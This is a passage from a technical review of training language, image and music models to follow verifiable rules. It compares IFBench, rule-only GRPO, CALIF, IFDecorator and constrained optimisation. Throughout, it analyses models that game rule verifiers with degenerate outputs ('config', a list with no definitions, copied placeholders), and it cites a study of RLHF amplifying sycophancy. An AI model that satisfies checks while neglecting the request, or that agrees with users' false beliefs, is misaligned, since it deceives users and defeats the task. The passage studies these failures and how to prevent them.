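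| 2 | Imitation, detailed text instructions | 52,768 examples |
| 3 | Reinforcement learning, music from text | 3,527 examples |
| 4 | Imitation, music from text and video | 60,000 examples |
| 5 | Reinforcement learning, music from text and video | 8,000 videos |

Stages 3 and 5 use DiffusionNFT with eight clips per prompt. In stage 3, the learned part of the reward comes from CMI-RM, and the total is

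$$R_3 = \frac{r_{\text{musicality}} + r_{\text{text match}}}{2} + r_{\text{tempo}} + r_{\text{key}}$$

In stage 5, the general model Qwen2.5-Omni acts as judge and also scores how well the music fits the video:

$$R_5 = \frac{r_{\text{musicality}} + r_{\text{text match}} + r_{\text{video match}}}{3} + r_{\text{tempo}} + r_{\text{key}}$$

Each of the three terms in these sums has a weight of 1. The tempo and key rewards run from 0 to 1, so together they can separate two clips by at most 2 points. Bhosale and colleagues don't state the scale of the learned scores, and without it readers can infer little about the real balance from the equal weights. Normalising the total afterwards can't correct an imbalance, since it rescales all the parts together.

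The description of CMI-RM suggests that the imbalance could be large, because the model's scores are unbounded. During part of its training, Ma and colleagues convert a raw score $s$ to a rating from 1 to 5 using $2\tanh(as + b) + 3$, with starting values of $a = 0.2$ and $b = 0$, but they drop the conversion when the model is in use. At those starting values, ratings of 4 and 2 correspond to raw scores of about 2.7 and −2.7. Two clips that far apart on both learned scores would differ by about 5.5 points in the stage 3 reward. Clips for the same prompt are probably much closer than that, and VIBE's developers may have rescaled the scores without mentioning it.

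The scale of the stage 5 judge is also unclear. Bhosale and colleagues publish a prompt with a scale from 1 to 5, but they used it with Gemini to evaluate the finished model. If Qwen2.5-Omni used the same scale, the quality scores of clips A and B would become 2.4 and 4.2. B's lead on quality would grow from 0.45 to 1.8, and the rules would need a weight above 4.5 to put A first.

The judge may also be unreliable. In Ma and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5-Omni's musicality scores had rank correlations of only 0.28 and 0.15 with people's ratings on two datasets. VIBE used a different prompt, so its judge may have done better, but if it didn't, much of the learned part of the stage 5 reward was noise.

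### What VIBE's results show

On ReelBench, a test set of short videos, VIBE sounded better than Video-Robin by some measures and worse by others.

| Measure | Video-Robin | VIBE |
|---|---|---|
| Fréchet audio distance from real music (lower is better) | 1.51 | 1.58 |
| Coverage of the variety in real music | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| ImageBind match between music and video | 0.102 | 0.089 |
| Gemini's overall rating, 1 to 5 | 2.75 | 2.84 |

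Coverage is the share of real clips that have a generated clip close to them. ImageBind measures how well a sound fits a picture, but it was not trained on music, so VIBE's lower ImageBind score is weak evidence of a poorer match.

Eighteen volunteers from the developers' institution, aged 18 to 30, also compared clips from seven systems on 20 videos. VIBE won 70% of comparisons with Video-Robin for audio quality but only 53% for musicality. Three people judged each pair, and their agreement had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.249, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If each option was equally popular overall, two judges agreed about 62% of the time.

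The number of comparisons behind each win rate is unclear. Bhosale and colleagues say that a majority vote decided each pair, so with 20 videos every win rate should be a multiple of 5%, but many are not. The study also didn't test whether the music had the requested tempo or key, so it provides no evidence about the rules.

The evidence on rules comes from automatic measurements that the developers published as a chart. VIBE beat both Video-Robin and a version of itself without stage 5 on all five measures of tempo and key. The developers conclude that stage 5 was the main cause of VIBE's improved instruction following.

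Stage 5 probably helped, but the comparison doesn't show which reward was responsible. Leaving out the stage removes the tempo and key rewards, the learned judge and the additional training prompts together. The version without stage 5 had also trained on tempo and key rewards in stage 3. Stage 4 may have undone some of that progress, because Gemini wrote the tempo and key labels for that stage by listening to the clips, and any wrong label would have taught the model to ignore the instruction.

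Bhosale and colleagues also trained versions without the learned rewards and versions without the rule rewards. Comparing these could have shown whether the learned rewards weakened the rules, but the researchers reported only audio quality and how well the audio matched the video. The table shows coverage for these versions and two others.

| Version | Coverage |
|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 0.52 |
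| Tempo and key rewards only | 0.22 |
| Learned rewards only | 0.21 |
| Both, with CMI-RM scoring clips against captions of the video | 0.08 |
| Both, with the Qwen2.5-Omni judge (VIBE) | 0.61 |

The developers take the gap between VIBE and the two single-reward versions as evidence that both kinds of reward are necessary. But each kind alone reduced coverage to less than half of what the model had without reinforcement learning, while the two together increased it. It is hard to see why a reward for tempo and key would offset the loss of coverage caused by a quality reward, or the reverse. Variation between training runs could also explain the differences, and the results table doesn't include a measure of that variation for coverage.

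The fourth version kept the tempo and key rewards but replaced the judge, and its coverage fell to 0.08. So the choice of learned reward may greatly affect the sound even when the rule rewards stay the same. To find out how it affects rule-following, the developers would need to report tempo and key accuracy for each version, ideally with several weights on the rule rewards.

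## When the rule is met and the request is not

Training on a rule can make a model neglect everything the rule doesn't check. In one test, DeepSeek V4 Pro, a language model from 2026, had to answer a request and include exactly five numbers. It replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4" and got full credit because the verifier only counted the numbers. When it received the request without the rule, it wrote a proper explanation. Language-model judges gave the explanation 9.33 out of 10 and the first reply 2.00.

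Yoon and colleagues found this example on IFBench, which adds checkable rules to ordinary requests. They compared frontier models on compliance and on answer quality, which they measured by averaging scores from GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Models that complied more often tended to give worse answers. All the models answered well without the added rules, so differences in general ability don't explain the pattern. Quality fell when the team added the rules, and it fell most in the models with the highest compliance. A ranking based on compliance alone can therefore favour models that neglect the request. Artificial Analysis, which compares AI models, uses only IFBench's compliance score to rate instruction following.

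The comparison doesn't show whether training caused the pattern. The OLMo 3 models offer better evidence, because their developers released versions from before and after reinforcement learning. In all three pairs that Yoon and colleagues compared, the later version followed more rules and gave worse answers. But the reinforcement learning also covered other tasks, so the rule reward may not be the only cause.

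### What rule-only training does to answers

In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) introduced IFBench and a training method that uses only verifiers. They added rules to ordinary requests and trained with GRPO. The training rules came from IFEval and from 29 new templates, none of which are among IFBench's 58. The table shows the results for Tulu 3 8B, starting from the version that had already gone through preference training.

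| Test | What it measures | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Types of rule used in training | 81.1 | 92.2 |
| IFBench | New types of rule | 25.5 | 44.6 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | General answer quality, according to a judge | 33.5 | 21.3 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 84.3 | 83.2 |
| MMLU | Academic subjects | 68.7 | 66.4 |
| BBH | Reasoning | 68.7 | 68.9 |

The model lost little of its knowledge or reasoning ability, but the quality of its answers fell sharply. AlpacaEval 2 consists mostly of ordinary requests with no added rules, so the damage extended beyond prompts that include rules.

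In one extreme published example, the request was a mathematics problem about how much a flower shop should cut its prices. The rules required at least 972 words, certain keywords and at least six highlighted sections. The model kept repeating the keywords in bold and did not work on the problem.

Pyatkin and colleagues also found that training with up to five or six rules per prompt worked better than training with up to three, even though IFEval's prompts have at most three and IFBench's at most two. A model did worse on IFEval if the numerical limits in its training never overlapped with those in the test, such as 20 to 40 sentences in training and 1 to 20 in the test. Training on a wider range that included the test values worked about as well as training on the test range itself, and often better.

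Another experiment compared GRPO with DPO, which trains on pairs of compliant and non-compliant answers, using the same prompts and verifiers. Both runs started from the same version of Tulu 3. The model trained with GRPO scored 89.7 on IFEval and 30.6 on IFBench, while the one trained with DPO scored 79.7 and 29.3. All these choices concern how well the model learns the rules, and none rewards it for answering the request.

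Yoon and colleagues repeated rule-only training on five model configurations: Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, each with and without a reasoning mode, and Tulu 3 8B. They used 95,373 prompts with one to five rules each. The average share of IFBench prompts for which responses met every rule rose from 26.98% to 44.93%, but answer quality, as rated by GPT-5.6 Sol, fell in all five configurations, from an average of 4.51 to 2.96 out of 10.

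The failures are easy to recognise. One user asked for definitions of preludes, caprichos, romances and ballads, in a list with "!?!?" in place of bullet points. After rule-only training, the model listed the four words with the right markers but defined none of them. When another user asked what a Python function does and said that no word could appear more than five times, the trained model answered only "config".

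### Whether the rule itself lowers quality

Some loss of quality is unavoidable. Pyatkin and colleagues cite a one-sentence summary in which each word must begin with the next letter of the alphabet. Even the best such summary will read worse than an ordinary one. The judges in both studies rated answers against the request without the rule, so they could mark an answer down for wording that the rule required.

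Yoon and colleagues' results make it possible to separate the quality lost by obeying the rules from the quality lost through neglect. On prompts where the original model broke a rule and the trained model obeyed them all, quality fell by an average of 2.05 points, and obeying the rules could explain part of that drop. But quality still fell by 1.26 points on prompts where both models obeyed every rule, even though the original model had shown that a better compliant answer was possible. In the Python example, the original model's answer explained the function within the word limit and scored 7 out of 10, while the trained model's answer, "Config", scored 1.

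The loss was largest for rules about individual words, on which the original models performed worst. Compliance also improved most on these rules, and the trained models' answers became much shorter. Shortening an answer is an easy way to satisfy a rule against repeating words, since a one-word answer can't repeat anything. The verifier scores a short answer as highly as a longer one if both comply.

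### Adding a preference-model bonus

Pyatkin and colleagues' remedy was a bonus from a learned reward model. If $V$ is the total reward from the verifiers and $s$ is the reward model's score, then

$$R = \begin{cases} V + 1 & \text{if } V > 0 \text{ and } s > 7 \\ V - 0.5 & \text{if } V > 0 \text{ and } s \le 7 \\ V & \text{if } V \le 0 \end{cases}$$

They chose 7 because it was close to the reward model's average score. With a single rule worth 1, a good answer that passes earns 2, a poor answer that passes earns 0.5, and any answer that fails earns 0, so a poor answer that follows the rule still earns more than a good one that breaks it.

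With several rules, a good answer can outscore a poor one that obeys more of them. If each rule is worth 1, a good answer that obeys two of three rules earns 3, while a poor answer that obeys all three earns 2.5. This scoring may suit a user who cares more about the quality of the answer than about the broken rule, but it doesn't treat the rules as hard constraints.

After 1,100 updates, the model trained with this reward scored 31.6 on AlpacaEval 2, recovering about 84% of the loss from rule-only training. It kept only about 45% of the gain from rule-only training on IFEval, where it scored 86.1, and a quarter of the gain on IFBench, where it scored 30. Pyatkin and colleagues describe its instruction following as slightly lower than the rule-only model's. The comparison may be uneven, because their runs typically took about 2,000 updates and compliance might have kept improving.

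### Checking whether the answer fulfils the request

Guo, Liang and colleagues (2025) argued in *IFDecorator* that a preference bonus only trades compliance against general quality. They wanted to reject shortcuts directly. For example, if a user asks for a blog post title in double angle brackets, like `<<title>>`, a program that looks for matching brackets will accept the literal text `<<title>>`, even though it is only a placeholder.

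One method asks a language model what the user intended and whether the response achieves it. The response is rewarded only if it passes this check, follows every scripted rule, and passes every item on a list of yes-or-no questions about qualities such as style.

A reward this strict could leave many groups with no successful response. To limit this, Guo and colleagues selected their training prompts by difficulty. They had the model Qwen2.5-32B try each prompt eight times, and kept the prompts on which one to four attempts passed both the scripts and the list of questions. After they removed mathematics, coding and reasoning tasks, 3,625 prompts remained.

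They also measured shortcuts separately from the reward. They wrote trap instructions that invite particular kinds of cheating, such as copying a placeholder, filling a list with dummy entries, or repeating a letter to reach a word count, and used simple pattern matching to detect whether the model cheated in those ways. The results never affect the reward, so training doesn't teach the model to avoid these particular patterns.

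Guo and colleagues report that the intent check reduced the share of traps that caught the model from 14.53% to 7.60%. In a run with only scripted rules, that share peaked at 65.74%. One model trained without the intent check scored 90.0% on IFEval even though it often took shortcuts. The traps detect only shortcuts that the team anticipated, and a model could find others.

With the intent check in place, Qwen2.5-7B's compliance on IFEval rose from 72.6% to 83.7%, and its average over 12 general benchmarks went from 66.95 to 67.18. Those benchmarks mostly test knowledge, reasoning and coding, which rule-only training barely damaged in Tulu 3, so the shortcut rate is better evidence than the benchmark average that the intent check works.

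These results used Qwen2.5-32B as the judge, and the judge's quality mattered. When the 7-billion-parameter model judged its own responses instead, it still reached 81.9% on IFEval, but its general average fell to 64.70.

### How CALIF uses the original model as a reference

Both of these remedies need another model to score answers during training. Yoon and colleagues designed CALIF to work without one. They start from Bayes' rule. For a request $x$, a rule $c$ and an answer $y$,

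$$p(y \mid x,c) = \frac{p(c \mid x,y)\,p(y \mid x)}{p(c \mid x)}$$

The denominator is the same for every answer, so the most probable answer is the one that maximises

$$\log p(c \mid x,y) + \log p(y \mid x)$$

The first term is high when the answer obeys the rule, and training uses the verifier's reward in its place. The second term is high when the answer would be a natural reply to the request if the rule were removed. Rule-only training omits the second term, so nothing in the reward discourages replies such as "config".

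CALIF replaces the second term with $\ell$, the answer's average log-probability per token given only the request. For Qwen3-1.7B, rule-only training lowered $\ell$ from −1.50 to −5.91, so the geometric mean of the token probabilities fell from about 22% to 0.3%.

Bayes' rule uses the total log-probability, not the average per token, but the total would favour very short replies. A 485-token answer at −1.50 per token totals about −728, while a ten-token reply at −5.91 per token totals about −59. Averaging removes this bias, but it can give a long, repetitive answer a very high average, because once a model has repeated a phrase several times, the next repetition is easy to predict.

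Yoon and colleagues saw this when they rewarded likelihood directly, adding a bonus of $0.1\,e^{\ell}$ to every answer that met at least one rule. Answers grew from 485 tokens to 1,677, and the share of distinct two-token sequences fell from 0.713 to 0.177. Compliance rose, but quality fell further than it had with the rule alone.

The bonus was tiny. It would have been about 0.022 at the average log-probability before training and 0.051 at the average after training. But group normalisation would magnify it whenever all the rollouts in a group obeyed the same number of rules.

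CALIF avoids this by giving its 0.1 bonus only to answers whose likelihood falls between those of the original model's answers with and without the rules, and by giving no reward to answers above that range. Answers below the range get no bonus because they may address the request less well than the original model did. If the lower limit turns out to be higher than the upper one, CALIF drops the bonus and keeps only the upper cut-off.

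The table shows what happened to Qwen3-1.7B when Yoon and colleagues removed parts of this design.

| Reward | Obeyed every rule | Quality (1–10) | Log-probability per token | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 22.22% | 3.98 | −1.50 | 485 |
| Rule only | 41.44% | 2.16 | −5.91 | 152 |
| Rule plus direct likelihood bonus | 36.78% | 1.91 | −0.68 | 1,677 |
| CALIF without the lower limit | 43.00% | 2.16 | −6.83 | 106 |
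| CALIF without the upper limit | 30.67% | 3.51 | −1.21 | 780 |
| CALIF | 28.78% | 4.01 | −1.42 | 550 |

Without the lower limit, the model wrote short, unnatural answers, much as it did with the rule alone. Removing the upper limit made its answers longer and more predictable. Only the complete version, with both limits, improved compliance without lowering quality.

Each limit comes from a single random answer, so it could be far from typical. To check whether this mattered, the team sampled eight answers for each limit and built a narrower and a wider range from the uncertainty in the averages. Both ranges gave results similar to those from the original range.

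### What CALIF gains and gives up

Across the five model configurations, CALIF raised the share of IFBench prompts on which the model obeyed every rule from 26.98% to 34.64%, while quality rose from 4.51 to 4.59. The gain in compliance was about 43% of the gain from rule-only training, which lowered quality. On prompts where the original and trained models both obeyed every rule, quality was almost unchanged (+0.01).

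CALIF also beat the original models in 40 of 45 comparisons on three other benchmarks, which cover a wider range of requirements, including some that no program can check. Rule-only training beat the original models in 14. It beat CALIF in only four, all on a measure of format, the one closest to the training rules.

Yoon and colleagues then compared CALIF with bonuses from a language-model judge, either the original model or the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B. An answer that met at least one rule got the same 0.1 bonus if the judge scored it above its average.

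| Model | Source of the bonus | Obeyed every rule | Quality (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B | CALIF | 29.78% | 5.23 |
| Tulu 3 8B | Original model as judge | 28.11% | 4.64 |
| Tulu 3 8B | Larger model as judge | 26.89% | 5.43 |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning | CALIF | 43.33% | 4.95 |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning | Original model as judge | 39.33% | 5.23 |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning | Larger model as judge | 41.00% | 5.32 |

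CALIF produced the highest compliance, and the larger judge produced the highest quality. The quality comparison somewhat favours the judges, because they used the same scoring prompt in training that GPT-5.6 Sol used in the test. CALIF's clearest advantage is that it needs fewer computing resources. It adds at most one pass through the original model for each rollout, while the larger judge needs memory for a 30-billion-parameter model and must generate a score each time.

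CALIF relies on the original model already answering the request well. If the model doesn't, staying close to its usual likelihoods keeps its answers mediocre. The average quality of 4.59 shows that CALIF preserved what the models could already do on these prompts and did little to improve it.

Language models supplied all the quality scores in this study, and no people rated the answers. These judges can favour long answers, which would exaggerate the harm from rule-only training, since it shortened them. But the longest answers in the ablation table had the lowest quality score, so GPT-5.6 Sol was not simply rewarding length. It also compared CALIF's answers with those of the rule-only models, in both orders, and preferred CALIF's on 1,065 of 1,500 prompts and the rule-only models' on 222. These checks strengthen the evidence that rule-only training made the answers worse, but they don't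 measure how much worse a human reader would find them.

### Why a stronger KL penalty is not enough

Like CALIF, a KL penalty keeps the trained model close to the original, but it improved rule-following less at about the same quality. Yoon and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on rules alone with seven penalty strengths, from 0 to 0.05. Stronger penalties reduced the damage to quality. At 0.05, quality was back to its original 3.98, but the model obeyed every rule on 23.00% of prompts, compared with 22.22% before training. CALIF reached 28.78%.

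The KL penalty has this effect because it discourages every change in how the model responds to a prompt, including the changes needed to obey the rule. CALIF lets the model change its answer freely as long as the new answer is about as natural a reply to the request as the old one. CALIF still worked when the team removed the KL penalty.

Guo and colleagues found that models trained without the intent check took many shortcuts, even with a KL penalty. When the intent check was used, adding a KL penalty of 0.005 slightly lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's scores on both IFEval and the general benchmarks.

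The size of CALIF's bonus mattered much less. Yoon and colleagues tried values from 0.001 to 1, and all of them improved compliance while preserving quality, although larger bonuses improved compliance less. Normalisation may explain why even 0.001 was enough. A bonus of 1 can outweigh the rules, because an answer inside the range that obeys one rule out of five would earn 1.2, while an answer below the range that obeys all five would earn 1.

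### Images and music

Image generators can also meet a rule while making the picture worse, as the oversized lettering in the *GDRO* tests showed. This doesn't always happen, since Zheng and colleagues' single-rule models kept about the same PickScore as the original model. But PickScore is itself a learned score, so it could miss faults it has not learned to recognise.

There is less evidence for music. Liu and Tang did not have listeners rate MusicRLVR's tunes, and they say the most likely misuse of their work is treating a compliance score as a quality score. Two other studies don't settle the question. Jaques and colleagues left the rules-only model out of their listening test, and VIBE's coverage fell about as much with the learned rewards alone as with the rule rewards alone.

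A tune that repeats one note would be the musical equivalent of "config". It never makes a large leap, never leaves the required pitch range, and can easily end on the right note, so Liu and Tang's verifiers would accept it under any of these rules. To look for this kind of degeneration, Liu and Tang computed simple statistics for tunes generated before and after training and for a sample of traditional Irish tunes.

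| Tunes | Different bars among the first eight | At most three pitches | Mostly repeated notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional Irish tunes | 83% | 0.0% | 0.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, before | 45% | 28.9% | 8.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, after | 38% | 22.9% | 1.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, before | 46% | 24.2% | 40.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, after | 51% | 28.1% | 52.0% |

The last column counts tunes in which more than half the notes repeat the pitch before them. Training nearly eliminated such tunes from the smaller model but made them the majority in the larger one. The smaller model also repeated whole bars more often, even when no form rule required repeated sections. On 332 prompts without a form rule where it wrote at least eight bars both before and after training, the share of distinct bars fell from 53% to 41%.

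The before-and-after figures in the table are not strictly comparable, because fewer than half of the untrained models' outputs were readable enough to include. The statistics also don't measure whether a tune is good, since repetition is a normal part of music. But the untrained models already wrote much more monotonous tunes than those in the Irish sample, and the rule reward did little to favor more varied ones.

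A listening test could use the same comparison that, for text, separated neglect from the loss of quality caused by following the rules. Listeners would compare tunes generated before and after training, using only prompts for which both tunes followed every rule. If they preferred the tunes from before training, the rules themselves could not explain the loss.

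## From a high pass rate to a hard constraint

MusicRLVR raised the rate at which Qwen3-4B met every rule from 16% to 81% of prompts in the mixed suite. About one tune in five still broke at least one rule. Better training could reduce the failures, but a reward combined with a KL penalty can't remove them all.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

Training with a KL penalty looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

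$$J(\pi) = E_{\pi}[R(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \rho)$$

where $\rho$ is the original model and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. The solution reweights the original model's outputs according to their reward:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\rho(y \mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

Here $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this into the objective gives $J(\pi) = \beta\,[\log Z - \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)]$. A KL divergence is zero when two distributions are equal and positive otherwise, so only $\pi^*$ maximizes $J$.

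Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, works out what this means for a pass-or-fail reward. If a pass earns $w$ and a fail earns 0, the optimum multiplies the weight of every passing output by $e^{w/\beta}$ and leaves the failing ones alone. With $p_0$ as the original pass rate and $p$ as the new one, the odds of passing become

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = e^{w/\beta} \cdot \frac{p_0}{1-p_0}$$

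Raising the pass rate from 16% to 99% multiplies the odds by about 520, which requires $w/\beta$ to be about 6.25. The table gives the ratio for other cases.

| Original pass rate | To reach 90% | To reach 99% | To reach 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.4% | 5.3 | 7.7 | 10.0 |
| 16% | 3.9 | 6.3 | 8.6 |
| 50% | 2.2 | 4.6 | 6.9 |

Each tenfold cut in failures requires raising the ratio by about 2.3, so no finite ratio reaches a 100% pass rate. Yet a policy that always passes has a finite KL divergence from the original model. If the original passes 16% of the time, that divergence is 1.83, compared with 1.76 for a policy that passes 99% of the time. But as the pass rate approaches 100%, each further gain adds so much divergence for its size that no finite reward can offset it.

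The same $\beta$ also produces very different pass rates from different starting points. Dymetman therefore suggests choosing a target rate, estimating $p_0$ from a batch of the original model's outputs, and solving for $\beta$.

Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, analysed GRPO with pass-or-fail rewards. Repeated updates bring the success rate to a fixed point above the original rate. This fixed point depends on the original rate and the strength of the KL penalty.

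### Why training stops short of the optimum

The KL penalty doesn't explain MusicRLVR's remaining failures. In the run with the binary reward, a pass earned 1 and $\beta$ was 0.04, a ratio of 25. By the formula, even a prompt that the original model solved once in a million attempts should have ended with a pass rate above 99.99%, but the measured rate on the mixed suite was 79.7%.

The formula assumes that training finds the best policy and that the network can represent it. Dymetman questions both assumptions and illustrates the second with three-token sequences in which the last token must equal the first. If each token can take three values, nine sequences pass. The policy chooses each token based only on the one before it, so the last token can't depend directly on the first. The policy can pass every time only if the middle token determines both ends, which limits it to at most three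 of the nine valid sequences.

A low $\beta$ can therefore reduce variety. In another of Dymetman's examples, one policy passes 93% of the time and keeps the passing outputs in their original proportions. A second passes 98% of the time but gives 88% of its probability to a single output. When $w/\beta$ is above about 16, the second policy has the higher objective value. Dymetman presents this collapse as a likely tendency, not a theorem about large models.

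Removing the KL penalty altogether doesn't solve the problem, because every policy that always passes then gets the same score, including one that writes the same tune every time.

### How a learned reward shifts the pass rate

Adding a learned score $s$ to the reward changes the odds again:

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{p_0}{1-p_0} \cdot e^{w/\beta} \cdot \frac{E_\rho[e^{s/\beta} \mid \text{pass}]}{E_\rho[e^{s/\beta} \mid \text{fail}]}$$

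The last factor is the average of $e^{s/\beta}$ over the original model's passing outputs, divided by the average over its failing outputs. If compliance lowers quality, the factor is usually below 1. For example, if every passing output scores exactly one point lower than every failing one, the factor is $e^{-1/\beta}$, which cancels one point of $w$.

Rare high-scoring outputs can affect the pass rate more than the average score does. Suppose every passing clip scores 0.1, while 99% of failing clips score 0 and the other 1% score 3. The passing clips have the higher average, and at $\beta = 2$ the learned reward multiplies the odds of passing by 1.02. At $\beta = 0.5$ it multiplies them by 0.24, because the few failing clips that score 3 now outweigh the passing clips' higher average.

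*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives the effect of a learned reward on any yes-or-no property of an output and applies the result to whether a chatbot agrees with a user's false belief. For each prompt, the researchers generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average.

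Another model then wrote several answers to each prompt, and the one with the highest reward was kept. Choosing from more answers made agreement more common on prompts where agreement scored higher and rarer on the others, so the score gap predicted the direction of the change.

Shapira and colleagues also calculated the smallest penalty that would stop the property from becoming more common. In the notation used here, the rule weight that keeps the learned reward from lowering the pass rate is

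$$w = \max\left(0,\ \beta \log \frac{E_\rho[e^{s/\beta} \mid \text{fail}]}{E_\rho[e^{s/\beta} \mid \text{pass}]}\right)$$

This weight differs from prompt to prompt, so calculating it for a large training set takes a lot of compute. They propose a single weight for all prompts to reduce this computation, but they did not test either correction in training.

### Setting a target pass rate

Constrained optimisation avoids choosing the weight in advance. The designer sets a target, such as 95%, and looks for the policy with the best quality among those that reach it:

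$$\max_\pi\ E_\pi[s] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \rho) \quad \text{subject to} \quad E_\pi[v] \ge p_{\text{target}}$$

where $v$ is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The usual method adds a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, a weight that changes during training. The policy trains on $\lambda v + s$, the familiar weighted sum, and after each batch the multiplier moves according to the measured pass rate $\hat p$:

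$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(p_{\text{target}} - \hat p)\big)$$

If the target is 95%, the measured pass rate is 80% and the step size $\eta$ is 0.1, the multiplier $\lambda$ rises by 0.015. It keeps rising while the rate is below the target and falls once the rate is above it. With several rules, each can have its own multiplier, as in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026), which separates hard constraints from soft objectives, whose weights are fixed.

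The multiplier responds to past failures, so it can be too high by the time the policy reaches the target, and the two may then oscillate. An unreachable target is worse. ACE-Step v1 never got more than 12.6% of keys right when Wang and colleagues trained it on exact matches. With a target of 95%, $\lambda$ would rise by at least 0.08 at every update until the quality score hardly mattered.

### Constrained training of language models

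*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) used a multiplier to train a chatbot to be helpful without being harmful. A reward model scored helpfulness and a separate cost model scored harm. Bradley–Terry scores have no natural zero, so a threshold on them would mean little. The team therefore also had annotators label each response as harmful or harmless, and trained the cost model to score harmful responses above zero and harmless ones below.

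Dai and colleagues first wrote the constraint as a cost of at most zero for every response. They judged this difficult to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they instead limited the average cost and added a safety margin that the designer can adjust. Human evaluators found the 7-billion-parameter model Alpaca more helpful and less harmful after three rounds of training. Each round also included new preference data, so the improvement can't be attributed to the multiplier alone. The team's comparison of the multiplier with a fixed weighting is more relevant, and they report that the multiplier balanced the two goals better.

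*Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the approach to multimodal models with a similar training process, which updates the logarithm of the multiplier:

$$\ln \lambda_{k+1} = \ln \lambda_k + \alpha\,\lambda_k\,J_C$$

where $J_C$ is a moving average of the cost, positive when the policy breaks the constraint. This keeps $\lambda$ above zero without clipping. However, each step is roughly proportional to $\lambda^2$, so a multiplier that has fallen close to zero is slow to recover.

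*Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) adds the multiplier to DPO. One version fixes it at a value from 1 to 4, and another adjusts it using a learned cost model. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) proposes replacing the changing multiplier with a fixed penalty.

A constraint can also limit the learned reward itself. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes a method that Moskovitz and colleagues introduced in 2023. The designer first trains a policy without a KL penalty to find the reward-model score beyond which real quality starts to fall. The designer then trains a second policy to reach that score while staying as close as possible to the original model, with no benefit for exceeding the score. The 2023 experiments used several rule-based rewards.

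Most of this evidence concerns chatbots and learned measures of harm. It supports using a multiplier to balance two goals, but it doesn't show how well a multiplier would keep a music generator to a specified tempo or key.

### Why a target holds only on average

An average cost can hide serious violations. If nine responses have a cost of −1 and one has a cost of +5, the average is −0.4, which satisfies a limit of zero. Pass-or-fail verdicts avoid this problem, because a very good pass can't cancel a failure. But a 95% target still lets 5% of outputs fail, and the failures may all come from the same kind of request.

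Using a single multiplier for all prompts makes this likely. Suppose that $\lambda/\beta$ is large enough to raise a prompt's pass rate from 50% to 99%, and that quality is unrelated to compliance. The same multiplier raises a pass rate of 1% only to 50%. If requests for 5/4 time start at 1%, a generator could meet its overall target while failing half of them.

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two stricter kinds of constraint. HC-RLHF (2025) replaces the limit on average cost with a guarantee that holds with high probability, and RAD (2026) constrains the whole distribution of costs. Neither guarantees that an individual output will comply.

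Testing has the same limitation. If 299 independent outputs all pass, a developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1% on prompts like those in the test, but the next output could still fail.

### Rejecting and reranking finished outputs

A system can enforce a rule on individual outputs by checking each one before delivering it. The simplest method is rejection sampling, which generates outputs until one passes. At a pass rate of 16% this takes 6.25 attempts on average, and at 80% it takes 1.25. The outputs that pass follow the original model's distribution with the failures removed. Rejection sampling draws from this distribution exactly, while the KL optimum of reward training only approaches it as $\beta$ goes to zero.

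Any real system has to limit the number of attempts. If no attempt passes, it can return an error or deliver a tune that breaks the rule. Only returning an error makes the rule a hard constraint, and some users then get no music.

Liu and Tang tested a version of this method on MusicConstraintBench. They generated eight tunes for each prompt and counted the prompt as solved if the verifier accepted any of them. The table compares this with generating one tune per prompt, for Qwen3-4B before and after training with the graded reward.

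| Suite | Untrained, one tune | Untrained, best of eight | Trained, one tune | Trained, best of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 0.160 | 0.393 | 0.807 | 0.897 |
| One rule | 0.225 | 0.685 | 0.985 | 1.000 |
| Four rules | 0.037 | 0.050 | 0.575 | 0.756 |
| Four rules, including an excluded pair | 0.008 | 0.052 | 0.362 | 0.624 |
| Values outside the training range | 0.010 | 0.090 | 0.310 | 0.448 |

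On the mixed suite, all eight of the trained model's attempts failed on about 10% of prompts. If every attempt had an independent 80% chance of passing on every prompt, all eight would fail only about three times in a million. Even a 50% chance would leave 0.4% of prompts unsolved. The single tunes were generated by always choosing the most probable token and the eight by random sampling, but that difference can't account for so large a gap. The model must have very little chance of solving some prompts, so repeated attempts don't help much with those.

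Even with 64 tunes per prompt, the untrained Qwen3-4B solved only 63.7% of the mixed suite, while the trained model solved 80.7% with one. The untrained Qwen3-8B needed 32 to 64 attempts to match its trained version. Training happens once, while extra attempts add computation to every request. Making multiple attempts with a trained model gave the best results.

Reranking can also use the learned reward. The system first discards every tune that fails the verifier, then delivers the remaining tune with the highest quality score. Filtering comes first because the highest-scoring tune overall could break the rule.

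### Constrained decoding

Constrained decoding applies the rule as the model generates its output. Before each token, a program sets the probability of every forbidden continuation to zero and rescales the rest. Liu and Tang note that earlier generators of written music applied hard rules only at this stage, if they used them at all.

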